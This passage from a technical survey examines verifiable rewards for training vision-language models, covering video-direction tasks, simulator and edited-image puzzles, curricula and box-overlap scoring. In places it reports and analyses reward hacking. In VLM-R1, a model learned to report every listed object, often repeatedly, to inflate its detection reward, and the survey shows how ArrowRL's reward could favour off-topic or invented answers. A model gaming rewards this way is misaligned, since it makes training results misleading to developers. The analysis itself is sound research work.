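Undecidable clips add noise to GRPO training, like any other question that a model can only guess. If a model always answers "forward", all nine responses are right on the original clip and wrong on the reversed copy, so neither provides a training signal for GRPO. A model may well start this way, since Qwen2-VL-7B called every clip in Matta and colleagues' test forward. Such a model can begin to improve through reinforcement learning only if random sampling sometimes produces "backward", or if SFT has already weakened its bias toward "forward".

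### Borders, cameras and compression

Pickup and colleagues collected 180 YouTube clips and left out giveaways such as animals walking head first, because they wanted to test for physics. Their best method compared small patterns of motion and got 75 to 90% right on three test sets. About 86% of the clips ran forward, so always answering "forward" would have done as well. But this imbalance couldn't help the method, because it scored each clip against a time-flipped copy, and reversing the clip reversed the sign of the score.

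In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames. The network identified the direction with 98% accuracy on UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. But 46% of the clips had black borders that compression had left not quite black, and changes in this faint residue over time revealed the direction. When the team set the borders to pure black, accuracy fell to 90%.

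The team then looked at the clips that the network classified most confidently. In some groups of these clips the camera tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. Camera operators follow conventions, so the network could recognise a reversed zoom without using the content of the scene. On clips that the team could stabilise, removing the camera motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. Roughly half of the network's original advantage over guessing had come from borders and camera work.

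With both cues removed, a network trained on Flickr videos scored 81% on other Flickr clips, the same as people did. A score of 81% is what you would expect from identifying the direction of 62% of the clips and guessing on the rest.

Re-encoding a reversed clip could leave traces too. Common video formats store many frames as changes from other frames, so the compression has a direction. To save a reversed clip, a program has to decode the frames, reverse their order and compress them again. Any patterns left by the first compression then run backward, and the reversed copy has been compressed one more time than the original.

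Wei and colleagues tested whether the direction of compression affected the network's accuracy, using videos that had never undergone this kind of compression. They compressed one copy of the videos forward and another backward with H.264, a common format, then trained and tested the network on every combination of these and the originals. Accuracy stayed between 58.1% and 59.1% in all of them. If the compression had revealed the video's direction, accuracy should have risen on the compressed versions and fallen when the training and test versions differed.

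That is reassuring for networks that receive only optical flow. Vision-language models receive the pixels, and a second round of compression might leave a slight blur even in a single frame. Compressing both copies identically would remove this difference. To check for leftover traces, a developer could give the model one random frame from each clip. The original and the reversed copy contain the same frames, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from an artefact.

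### The time-direction task in Cosmos-Reason1

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* favoured clips with large motion. This excludes clips where almost nothing moves, such as an empty street, but not clips whose motion looks the same in both directions, such as a swinging pendulum. The paper doesn't mention removing borders or stabilising the camera.

The SFT data came from 30,000 short clips and their reversed copies. A vision-language model wrote the reasoning, and the team gave the model each clip's direction so that its explanations would make sense. The examples therefore show how to justify a known direction, which is easier than working it out. The team kept the explanations for both directions similar in style and length so that these features wouldn't reveal the answer.

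A further 9,994 questions, with "forward" and "backward" as the options, were set aside for reinforcement learning. The training run sampled from them about 7,100 times, so at least 2,800 were never used. More reversed clips would have been easy to make, but this run already had more questions than it could use.

On 100 test clips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.2% before NVIDIA's training, 56.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 64.5% after reinforcement learning. The final model did better on the other two generated tasks, scoring 94.0% on the patch puzzle and 86.0% on vanishing objects. After correcting for guessing, its scores correspond to knowing 29% of the answers on video direction, 92% on the patch puzzle and 72% on vanishing objects.

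With only 100 clips, the 95% interval for the final score runs from about 55 to 74%. The final model was therefore better than chance on clips like these, but the 56.0% after SFT could easily be luck. The gain of 8.5 points is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero if 25 or more answers switched between right and wrong. NVIDIA's team says that the direction of time remains a challenge for the model.

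The published example is a backward-running clip of a hand, a container and pink powder. Before reinforcement learning, the model described someone pouring powder into a bowl, called pouring a normal thing to do and answered "forward". It had recognised the activity and relied on the usual order of events. After reinforcement learning, it wrote that the powder in the container increased while the powder in the bucket decreased, and correctly answered "backward".

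The second response does use a change over time, which is what the reward should encourage. But its argument is incomplete, because the container would also fill while the bucket emptied if someone were scooping powder out. The powder rising through the air shows that the video runs backward. NVIDIA's team mentions this in its description of the clip, but the model's response doesn't.

The model scored 52.1% on Matta and colleagues' clips, within one standard error of chance. Their figures imply that it correctly labelled about 83% of the reversed clips but only 22% of the forward ones, so it answered "backward" about four times in five. They suspect that it was trained on too many reversed clips during reinforcement learning, although NVIDIA's team says it balanced the answers. If the model had a similar bias on NVIDIA's own clips, a single correct answer of "backward" for the pink powder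 clip is weak evidence of understanding.

### ArrowRL: a reward for answering differently

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, use reversal in another way. They found that vision-language models often describe a clip and its reverse identically, for example calling both "unwrapping". Their method, ArrowRL, asks the model to describe a video or answer questions about it, and rewards responses that differ from what the model says when the video runs backward. It works as follows:

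1. The model writes eight responses to a question about the forward video and one response to the same question about the reversed video.
2. Each of the eight earns a fidelity reward for resembling the target answer.
3. Each also earns a reverse reward for not resembling the response to the reversed video.
4. GRPO compares the totals within the group.

The reward for response $o_i$ is

$$r_i = S(o_i, o^*) + \alpha\,[1 - S(o_i, \tilde{o})]$$

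Here $o^*$ is the target answer, $\tilde{o}$ is the response to the reversed video, and $S$ measures similarity from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice answers, $S$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For captions and open-ended answers, the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct estimates $S$, so most of ArrowRL's reward isn't strictly verifiable. The weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.5.

In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, a hand puts cheese on a table, and the model describes the reversed video as someone picking up cheese. The response "arranging various types of cheese" earns a reverse reward of 0.6, and one about placing a piece on the table earns 0.8, so vague descriptions that would fit both directions earn a lower reward.

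This suits questions whose answer depends on the order of events, such as whether someone is installing a light bulb or removing it. It makes no sense for questions about the colour of the lamp or about a pendulum, because the correct answer is the same in both directions. Xue and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to 0 whenever the response to the reversed video has a similarity above 0.5 to the target. They also selected training questions that are sensitive to order. The training set has 11,800 open-ended questions, 11,700 captioning examples and 1,100 questions about playback direction.

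The direction questions use an ordinary accuracy reward instead of the reverse reward. The model sees a clip and its reversed copy one after the other, separated by two seconds of black, and has to say which one runs backward. Reversing this joined video produces the same video, so the right answer doesn't change, and it would be a mistake to reward the model for changing its answer.

### Can arbitrary differences earn the reward?

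The reverse reward alone would be easy to exploit, because an unrelated response, such as one about a dog on a beach, would also differ from the response to the reversed video. The fidelity reward is meant to prevent this. Suppose the target is "a person puts cheese on a board" and the response to the reversed video is "a person picks up cheese". With invented but plausible similarities, four responses would score as follows.

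| Response | Similarity to target | Similarity to reversed response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts cheese on a board | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| Handles some cheese | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A dog runs on a beach | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Picks up cheese | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The correct response scores well above the others, but a nonsense response scores higher than one that describes the right scene in the wrong direction. If all the other responses in a group said "picks up cheese", training would reinforce the nonsense response about the dog. A pretrained model rarely produces such a response, and GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages it further.

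Invented details are a more realistic risk. Suppose the model adds a false detail that lowers its response's similarity to both texts by the same amount, $d$. The response loses $d$ in fidelity and gains only $0.5d$ from the reverse reward, so its total reward falls. The detail would raise the total only if it lowered the similarity to the reversed response more than twice as much as the similarity to the target. If $\alpha$ were above 1 instead of 0.5, even equal reductions would raise the total.

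Multiple-choice questions with more than two options would be easier to exploit. A wrong option earns 0.5 if it differs from the response to the reversed video and nothing if it matches. In a group without a correct answer, training would therefore push the model towards an arbitrary option that differs from that response. ArrowRL avoids this because its only multiple-choice questions are about direction.

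An experiment could test whether the gains come from sensitivity to time or from a general tendency to give different responses. It would replace the response to the reversed video with one to an unrelated video and check whether the gains disappear. Xue and colleagues don't report such a control.

### AoTBench and the results

Xue and colleagues built a test, AoTBench, because models can answer many ordinary video questions with the frames in any order. It has three parts:

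- The direction questions use 500 examples from UCF101 and 144 from Hollywood shots that Wei and colleagues had collected because the films deliberately show them in reverse.
- The caption questions ask the model to match videos with captions written for the forward and reversed versions.
- The remaining 1,800 questions come from existing tests. For each candidate, Xue and colleagues measured how much three models' probabilities for the options shifted when the video ran backward, and kept those with the largest shifts.

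The table shows accuracy in percent before and after ArrowRL. Chance level is 39.3% for the order-sensitive questions and 50% for the rest.

| Model | Direction, films | Direction, UCF101 | Choose the caption | Choose the video | Order-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.0 → 69.1 | 51.6 → 72.6 | 62.3 → 68.8 | 56.3 → 57.1 | 44.3 → 51.1 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 50.0 → 54.2 | 51.6 → 57.4 | 62.4 → 66.1 | 56.3 → 57.9 | 46.2 → 53.2 |
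| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 → 51.4 | 51.6 → 54.8 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 53.4 → 55.6 | 49.6 → 58.8 |

All the scores rose, but only Qwen2-VL-7B became much better at telling direction. Part of its gain on UCF101 could come from the borders and camera habits that Wei and colleagues found in that dataset, because ArrowRL also trained on UCF101 clips. Its similar gain on Hollywood films makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

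The gains on order-sensitive questions are more consistent. Xue and colleagues used two of the three trained models, along with a third model, to select these questions, and removed those that all three selecting models got right. That lowers the two trained models' starting scores and could exaggerate their improvement. Qwen2-VL-7B wasn't used in the selection and still gained 6.8 points, so the effect seems real. On TempCompass and TVBench, existing tests that Xue and colleagues didn't filter, the three trained models gained 1.0 to 2.9 points.

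Xue and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Across all AoTBench questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2% before training, 55.6% after training without the reverse reward, 58.3% with the reverse reward always on and 60.7% with the full method. SFT on the same data gave 57.4%.

These averages give the direction questions only a tenth of the weight. If the table's five columns count equally, the four ArrowRL figures become 54.2%, 55.3%, 57.9% and 58.0%. The reverse reward still helps, but switching it off for unsuitable questions makes almost no difference. On UCF101 direction questions, training without the reverse reward did better than the full method, at 59.2% against 54.8%. Training a model to describe a video differently in reverse evidently doesn't teach it to identify which version is reversed.

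### From chance to 98%

In NVIDIA's 2025 test, GPT-4o scored 50% and OpenAI's o1 scored 51%. Later that year, on Matta and colleagues' clips, GPT-5 scored 56.1%, GPT-4.1 60.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.1%. More frames helped little: GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with two frames per second and 60.6% with all thirty. More reasoning didn't help much either, as Gemini scored highest at its lowest reasoning setting.

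In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) passed the human score of 89.2% on the same test, reaching 98.1% with a much smaller language model of seven billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. Their GPT-4o and Gemini scores come from Matta and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how the leading general-purpose models of 2026 perform.

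Han and colleagues first looked for where information about direction gets lost. They trained a small classifier on the output of several vision encoders. It scored 50.7% with the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, which processes frames largely one by one, and 88.8% with V-JEPA, which relates frames to each other from the start. The network connecting the encoder to the language model can also lose the information. With 256 tokens per video, accuracy was 92.0% when this network kept all 16 time steps and 78.8% when it merged them into four.

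This may explain some of Cosmos-Reason1's trouble, since it starts from Qwen2.5-VL and a reward can't reinforce a distinction that never reaches the language model. But ArrowRL brought Qwen2-VL-7B to about 70% on direction questions, even though that model's encoder also looked useless in Han and colleagues' test. Perhaps the language model can infer some of the order by comparing frames itself, especially when the input shows both versions of a clip side by side.

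The 98.1% may partly reflect familiar footage, because some of the training video came from Moments in Time, which also supplied the test clips. But familiarity isn't the main reason for the success, since a similar model whose training for this task used only Something-Something, a separate collection of videos of people handling objects, still reached 95.1%.

A score above the human level could also mean that the model uses traces people can't see, such as compression patterns. The 148 back-and-forth clips that Matta and colleagues left out would be a good test of this. People get 61.1% of them right, so a model that scored 95% on them would probably be using something other than the physics.

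## Answer keys from simulators and from edited images and videos

Besides reversing a clip, a program can make a question by deleting an object from a simulated scene, turning part of a video upside down or cutting a hole in a photograph. In a simulator, the program builds the whole scene, so it has a record of every object's position and speed.

Questions with answer keys from simulators or from edited images and videos take almost no effort to make, but many of them are useless for training. A question is useful only if the evidence for its answer is visible in the model's input, the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and the skill that solves it is close to one that developers want.

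### Did anything vanish?

NVIDIA's third generated task for Cosmos-Reason1 is about object permanence, the fact that things still exist when out of sight. The clips come from Libero, a simulator with 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The program picks a setup, rearranges the objects and replays a recorded sequence of arm movements. Meanwhile, a camera pointed at the centre of the table moves to a second viewpoint and then back to near the first. Some objects pass out of sight as it moves. Once an object is completely hidden, the program may delete it. The question is whether anything disappeared that should still be there.

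No frame shows an object disappearing, so the model has to compare what was visible before and after. But because the camera returns close to its starting point, the model may often need to compare only the first and last frames, without keeping track of anything while it is hidden.

For SFT, NVIDIA's team made 10,000 clips and had an intermediate version of Cosmos-Reason1 write the reasoning. The prompts included hints about which objects vanished, which the team removed from the finished examples. The team had another 10,087 questions for reinforcement learning, more than the run used. On 100 test clips, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.8% before NVIDIA's training, 82.0% after SFT and 86.0% after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 scored 48% and 49%, no better than guessing. SFT added 33.2 points, while the 4 points added after reinforcement learning could be luck on a test this small.

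The test clips come from Libero too, so these scores don't show whether the model would notice a missing cup in real footage. Deleting an object can also change other parts of the picture. Its shadow may vanish while the object is out of sight, or something leaning on it may start to move. A model that learned to look for these side effects would earn the reward in Libero but learn little that is useful elsewhere.

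### Questions computed from a scene

*Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (Pyo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) computes answers from the geometry of very simple scenes. Some are flat maps of labelled points, lines and areas, and others are rendered arrangements of cubes. One question asks which points lie inside the area that is inside area P2. A database query finds that area, P1, and a second query finds the two points in it. Questions can combine up to five such steps, and the accuracy reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the computed one.

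A simulator's record also covers things the camera can't see, so an answer can be correct but impossible to work out from the picture. Pyo and colleagues therefore ask only about cubes that show enough of their surface and stand clearly apart from their neighbours. They also discard questions with a redundant step. If a model has to find the cubes that are to the left of one cube and behind another, and every cube to the left of the first is also behind the second, the model could skip the second condition and still be right.

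They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SFT on 23,800 questions with written-out steps, then with GRPO on 1,736 new questions. Accuracy on unseen scenes rose from 13.0% to 67.5% after SFT and to 70.5% after GRPO. GRPO made no difference on one-step questions but added 4 points on five-step questions. They did not test SFT on the new questions in place of GRPO, so some of the gain from GRPO may come from the additional data.

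The quality of the written steps mattered more. SFT on the answers alone reached 59.9% overall and 44.7% on five-step questions. With deliberate errors in the steps, the model did worse on five-step questions than with no steps at all, scoring 40.4%.

The full training also helped outside these artificial scenes, raising 17 of 20 scores across four models and five existing tests of spatial reasoning. On CV-Bench, which asks about counts, positions and depth, the smallest Qwen model rose from 71.2% to 80.2%. That is a good result for training on cubes and labelled shapes, but these scores don't separate the effect of the reward from that of SFT.

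Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, train a language model on physics problems without pictures. A program connects blocks, pulleys and slopes at random, runs the result in the physics simulator MuJoCo and describes the setup in words. The model then has to work out a quantity such as the speed of a block after three seconds. An answer within 5% of the simulator's value earns the reward.

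Sometimes the simulation departs from the description, for example when a block hits a pulley. The program detects the sudden jump in acceleration and discards the rest of the recording.

The program's check for shortcuts is especially useful. It simulates each scene again with one part removed or one joint locked in place, and drops the question if the answer stays the same, because that part of the scene didn't matter. This removes about 15% of the questions. A three-billion-parameter model solved 5.7% of mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. The test has only 77 problems, so the filter's apparent benefit is about five problems. On 512 textbook problems, the filtered training raised the score from 31.9% to 39.5%, so the model learned something that applies to real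 physics problems.

The same check would work for simulated video. A developer could delete an object, render the scene again and drop any question about that object's effects if the answer stays the same.

Simulated video poses a further problem because it looks different from real footage. *SIMS-V* (2025), which produced more than 200,000 questions from simulated indoor scenes for supervised training, describes transfer to the real world as a fundamental challenge for computer vision. One remedy is to improve the graphics, as in *See, Remember, Explore* (2026), which describes more than 6,000 simulated indoor scenes with extra visual detail to narrow the gap. Another is to edit real videos, so that only the alteration is artificial.

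### Editing real videos

He and colleagues, whose displacement rule for clip puzzles gives partial credit, started from a problem with existing video questions. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered each question eight times, most questions came out either all right or all wrong, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. They put this down to questions that were too easy and to faulty answer keys written by weaker models. Their replacement is a set of 30,000 questions of three kinds:

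- In anomaly grounding, a program alters one stretch of a video, for instance by rotating it or shuffling its frames. The model has to give the start and end times, and the reward is the overlap with the true interval.
- In object counting, the program pastes circles, rectangles and triangles onto a few frames, and the model has to count each shape.
- In the temporal jigsaw, the model has to restore the order of shuffled segments.

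The team also built a 2,700-question test from these tasks, called VIUBench. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.5% on it before training and 51.9% afterwards, compared with 58.7% for GPT-5 and 16.1% for random guessing. The model improved much more at spotting frames that look odd than at noticing events that are out of order. Its score rose from 21% to 94% for finding a zoomed-out stretch, which looks odd as soon as it appears, but only from 14% to 41% for finding shuffled frames, which each look normal individually.

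He and colleagues report an average gain of 5.1 points over 17 tests when the model receives up to 48 frames. But the model gained 32.4 points on one of these tests, VIUBench, because it consists of the training tasks. Over the other 16, the average gain is 3.4 points and the median is 1.5. The table groups these 16 tests by type and lists the gains in points.

| Type of test | Average gain | Largest gain | Average of the other three |
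|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 3.6 | VinoGround, 10.6 | 1.2 |
| Long videos | 1.0 | LVBench, 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Finding a described moment | 5.6 | QVHighlights, 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Complex reasoning | 3.4 | VCRBench, 7.9 | 1.9 |

Every score rose, but the largest gains were on tests that resemble the training tasks. QVHighlights requires a start and end time, as anomaly grounding does, and VCRBench requires putting clips in order. VinoGround answers also depend on the order of events.

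The counting task trains the model to look carefully at every frame and keep a tally of the pasted shapes. It involves no physics, because the shapes don't fall, collide or pass behind anything, and the model can ignore the video underneath them. Training on counting alone still raised the score on Video-MME, a broad test of video understanding, by 0.8 points, at least as much as training on either of the other tasks. Gains of this size on general tests are therefore weak evidence that a model understands motion or cause and effect any better.

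### Strict rewards, speed changes and annotated data

The team also compared its graded rewards with strict ones, which give credit only for an exactly correct answer. The table shows scores on Video-MME and on Charades-STA, a test of finding the moment in a video that matches a description.

| Training tasks | Video-MME, strict | Video-MME, graded | Charades-STA, strict | Charades-STA, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
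| None | 64.1 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Anomaly grounding | 64.7 | 64.8 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Counting | 64.7 | 64.9 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| Jigsaw | 64.3 | 64.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| All three | 64.8 | 65.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |

He and colleagues conclude that strict rewards make training inefficient and unstable. This is convincing for anomaly grounding, because a model almost never gives both times exactly, so every answer in most groups scores zero. Training with the strict reward also gave worse results on Charades-STA than no training. For the other tasks, the two kinds of reward led to scores within half a point of each other on these tests.

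Training on one task could also hurt another skill. Training on anomaly grounding with graded rewards lowered the VCRBench score from 7.4% to 4.1%. Training on all three tasks raised it to 10.7%, which is about 5 points below the score from training on the jigsaw alone.

Of the 14 alterations that the team tried for anomaly grounding, speeding up or slowing down a stretch of video worked worst. The answer key is right, because the program records exactly where it changed the speed. But Qwen3-VL receives a written timestamp with each frame, and the team kept these evenly spaced, as if the video ran at normal speed throughout. The model did poorly even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the timestamps and judge by the motion, and the fast-forward version even seemed to do harm. The team suspects that the model relies too heavily on timestamps, which are reliable in ordinary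 videos, to set them aside.

The team also compared its 30,000 generated questions with two annotated sets of similar size, LongVideoReason and ReWatch. Training on LongVideoReason lowered the Video-MME score from 64.1% to 63.6%, while ReWatch raised it to 64.7% and the generated questions raised it to 65.2%. On Charades-STA, the generated questions led by about half a point. They had a clear lead only on VCRBench, which resembles the jigsaw. Other models had written the labels in both annotated sets, so the comparison doesn't show that generated questions are better than ones written by people.

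### Editing photographs

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *SSL-R1*, made five kinds of puzzle from the 118,000 COCO photographs that Wu and colleagues used for their jigsaws. The model has to do one of the following:

- work out how far a picture has turned, given the original;
- pick the crop that comes from the same photograph as another crop;
- choose the piece that fills a hole covering half the picture;
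- put nine shuffled tiles in order;
- match six numbered points on a picture with the same points after the program has distorted it.

*PuzzleCraft* uses three similar puzzles: rotation, missing patch and jigsaw. Its missing-patch puzzle is harder to guess because the distractors include mirrored, rotated and recoloured copies of the right patch.

Both teams trained a separate model on each puzzle and tested it on ordinary questions about images. The table shows the change in average score, in points. The two columns use different models and mostly different tests, so only the order of the puzzles within each column can be compared.

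| Puzzle | Xie and colleagues, 3B model, 13 tests | *PuzzleCraft*, 7B model, 9 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matching points | +2.1 | not used |
| Ordering tiles | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| Rotation | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Same photograph | +1.6 | not used |
| Missing piece | +1.5 | −0.1 |

Ordering tiles did better than rotation in both studies, and the missing-piece puzzle came last. The *PuzzleCraft* model improved from 21% to 63% on its missing-patch puzzle, but this didn't help with anything else. A likely reason is that a model can find the right patch by matching edges, as with jigsaw tiles.

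Point matching helped most on DA-2K, a test of relative depth, where the score rose from 51.9% to 58.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the puzzle makes the model use three-dimensional cues. That is doubtful, because the distortion they give as an example, an affine transformation, only stretches, turns or slants a flat picture, so matching the points requires no sense of depth. If the depth questions also refer to marked points, practice at finding small numbered marks may explain more of the gain.

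Training on one puzzle rarely improves performance on another. In *PuzzleCraft*, training on jigsaws lowered the rotation score from 53% to 34%, and training on missing patches lowered the jigsaw score from 26% to 18%. Xie and colleagues report more improvement across puzzles, but much of it only brings the model up to chance level. Their untrained model scored 18.6% on four-way rotation questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, and training on tile ordering raised this to 27.7%. The exception is recognising crops from the same photograph, which improved from 47% to at least 85% whichever puzzle was used for training. The model seems to have largely had this ability already and needed only a little training to use it.

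The obvious solution to this is to mix puzzles, and it works for the puzzles themselves. The *PuzzleCraft* model scored 83% on rotation after mixed training, compared with 71% after training on rotation alone. The benefit for ordinary questions is less clear. Xie and colleagues got their best average, 58.3%, by combining all five puzzles. The best single puzzle gave 57.0%, but the combined run took twice as many steps. In *PuzzleCraft*, the mixture did slightly worse than jigsaws alone for the 7B model and slightly better for a 3B model.

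*PuzzleCraft* also shows that the gain from jigsaw training depends on how the model answers. When the model reasoned in writing, training raised its average on six tests from 72.9% to 75.7%. When it answered directly, the average rose only from 74.9% to 75.2%. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain makes up for the accuracy that the untrained model loses by reasoning. Some of the gain comes from better vision, or at least from changes to the vision encoder, because the model kept only about half of its gain over the nine tests when the encoder was frozen during training.

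### Making the tasks hard enough

Developers can make a generated task easier or harder by changing its settings. With a fixed set of human-written questions, they have to commission new ones when the set becomes too easy for a model. In VIUBench, increasing the number of video segments from six to eight lowers GPT-5's score from 39% to 27%, and pasting more shapes onto more frames lowers its counting score from 88% to 70%.

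Xie and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard version of each of their five puzzles, and the hard version gave larger gains on ordinary tests for all but one. The exception was rotation, where steps of 45 degrees worked less well than steps of 90. The reward curves suggest that easy puzzles stop helping once the model can solve them. The model soon got nearly every rotation and same-photograph question right, and from then on most groups of answers contained no wrong answer to learn from. But difficulty isn't the only factor, since the model kept improving on the missing-piece puzzle throughout training and that puzzle still helped least.

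A task can also be too hard for a model at first. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model on generated mazes of controlled difficulty. After training, the model solved some mazes that the original model had failed in all of many attempts. With GRPO, a model can't learn from a maze it never solves, so it presumably learned a method on easier mazes and extended it to harder ones. The trained model also improved on two tests of route-finding on real maps.

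Developers can adjust difficulty during training as well. The simplest method, which Prabhudesai and colleagues use, is to replace questions whose groups have identical rewards until the batch contains only mixed ones. *PuzzleCraft* instead keeps all the questions and gives each group a weight:

$$w = 4\,d\,(1-d)\,\sqrt{e}$$

Here $d$ is the group's average reward, and $e$ measures the variety of its answers from 0 to 1. The term $d(1-d)$ is largest when the average reward is one half and zero when all the responses are completely right or all are completely wrong. For multiple-choice puzzles, $e$ is the entropy of the chosen options, which is 0 if all the responses choose the same option and 1 if they are spread evenly. For jigsaws, $e$ depends on the number of different arrangements among the responses.

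Suppose a question has six options, and one of eight responses is right. The group's weight is 0.20 if the other seven all choose the same wrong option, and 0.43 if they are spread over all five wrong options. The weight multiplies the update, not the reward, so GRPO's standardisation couldn't cancel it.

*PuzzleCraft* justifies the variety term by arguing that repeated answers shrink the advantages. This reasoning is questionable, because both groups in this example have one reward of 1 and seven of 0, so their advantages are identical. A wrong answer that the model gives seven times out of eight might even be the mistake most worth correcting.

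The experimental support is modest too. On nine tests, the method beat two curricula based only on difficulty by more than 2.5 points. Six of those tests also have results for a run without a curriculum. On these, that run averaged 75.3%, the full method 75.7% and the two difficulty-only curricula about 73.5% each. All four runs used GRPO-CARE, a variant of GRPO that encourages reasoning consistent with the answer. The difficulty-only curricula therefore did worse than no curriculum, and the full method, which also accounts for variety, did better than no curriculum by less than half a point, which could be chance. The run without a curriculum also earned higher puzzle rewards than the full method, so choosing between them by puzzle reward alone would have meant picking the one that did slightly worse on other tests.

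## Scoring positions, counts and other answers that are not choices

A rule can also score answers without a list of options if the answers are numbers. For example, the reward in the anomaly task from He and colleagues measures how well two stretches of time overlap. Similar rules can score a box around a mug, a point on a door handle, a count of screws or a distance in metres. Blind guesses rarely succeed on such questions, but the developer has to decide how much error to accept.

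### Overlap between boxes and time intervals

The usual measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

Here $P$ is the model's box and $T$ is the box in the answer key. Suppose the correct box around a mug is 100 by 100 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67.

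For time intervals, *Beyond Scalar IoU* (2026) gives the same formula with durations instead of areas. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 12 to 22, the two intervals share 8 of the 12 seconds they cover together, so the score is again 0.67. *TimeThink* (2026) points out that stretching the answer doesn't help. Answering with the whole of a one-minute video would include the event but score only 10/60, or 0.17.

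IoU can give very different mistakes nearly the same score. A loose box with a margin of 20 pixels on every side of the mug scores 10,000/19,600, or 0.51. A box that covers only half the mug scores 0.50, although the loose box would probably be more useful to a robot.

Plain IoU gives zero to any answer that doesn't overlap the correct interval, however close it is. In an example from *TAR* (2025), a method for finding moments in videos, the model answers 15.4 to 18.0 seconds for an event that lasts from 3.4 to 12.2 seconds. Plain IoU scores this answer 0, while *TAR*'s softer version scores it −0.21, which still reflects its distance from the event.

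Some developers deliberately stop rewarding a tighter fit once a box passes a set IoU. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a report on a general vision-language model, describes a reward that reaches its maximum at an IoU of 0.5, so the loose box around the mug would earn the full reward. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find objects in crowded pictures, also counts all matches above 0.5 equally. Its team tried rewards that measured the fit more finely and found no consistent improvement.

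A model can draw a perfect bounding box through poor reasoning, just as it can pick the correct letter on a multiple-choice question. If the task is to locate the mug nearest the edge of the table, a model that always picks the red mug gets full marks whenever the red mug is nearest.

### Superfluous boxes

With several objects, the rule also has to pair the model's boxes with the true ones. A simple method takes the best-fitting prediction for each true box and averages the IoUs. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) points out that five nearly identical boxes around one object score as well as a single box under this method. Its own rule pairs each box at most once, so the other four count as errors.

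Letting one predicted box match several objects can also reward a model for drawing too few boxes. Under the formula in *GroundingPI* (2026), a single box that has an IoU of 0.7 with each of three tightly stacked plates would score 1.05, while three perfect boxes would score 1. *GroundingPI* combines this score with a stricter one.

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how a model exploited a detection reward during training. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a list of things to find, including some that weren't in the picture. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard score based on how many of the boxes are right and how many of the objects the model finds. The usual software leaves out categories that are absent from the answer key, and the reward was calculated for one picture at a time, so boxes for things absent from that picture did not lower the reward. The model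 learned to report everything on the list, often several times, and its responses became much longer.

To correct this, Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)$$

A response with ten boxes for two objects then keeps a fifth of its score. The table shows the results on two detection tests.

| Training | COCO subset | OVDEval |
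|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain mAP | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, corrected reward | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training with the plain reward made the model worse. On the COCO subset, it drew more boxes but still found about 33% of the objects, and the share of its boxes that were correct fell from 56% to 46%.

The correction leaves a smaller loophole because it only counts boxes. If a picture contains three of the listed objects and the model finds two, the model can add a box for something absent without penalty. *Youtu-VL*'s detection reward counts boxes for unseen classes as errors, which should close this loophole.

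Partial credit for rough boxes can also encourage unnecessary ones. In a spot-the-difference task, *EviRover* (2026) accepts matches with an IoU as low as 0.1 so that roughly placed boxes earn some credit. If every match counted fully, any extra box that even loosely matched a difference the model had missed would raise the score. *EviRover* therefore weights each match by the square of its IoU. If the current score is 0.5, another box then raises it only if that box's IoU is above 0.5.

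However, adding a separate reward term for every possible fault can make training unstable. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), this happened with a reward that had six parts and 15 adjustable settings. IoU plus a small format reward worked better.

### Points and paths

When the answer is a point, the simplest rule gives a reward of 1 if the point lies inside the target region and 0 otherwise. This rule is common in training models to click on screens. *UI-AGILE* (2025) objects that a click on the edge of a button earns as much as one in the centre, and uses a reward that falls with distance from the centre. But the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that graded rewards performed about as well as the simple rule. A button works wherever it is pressed, so the exact position of the click matters little, but a robot that has to grasp a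 mug may need more precision.

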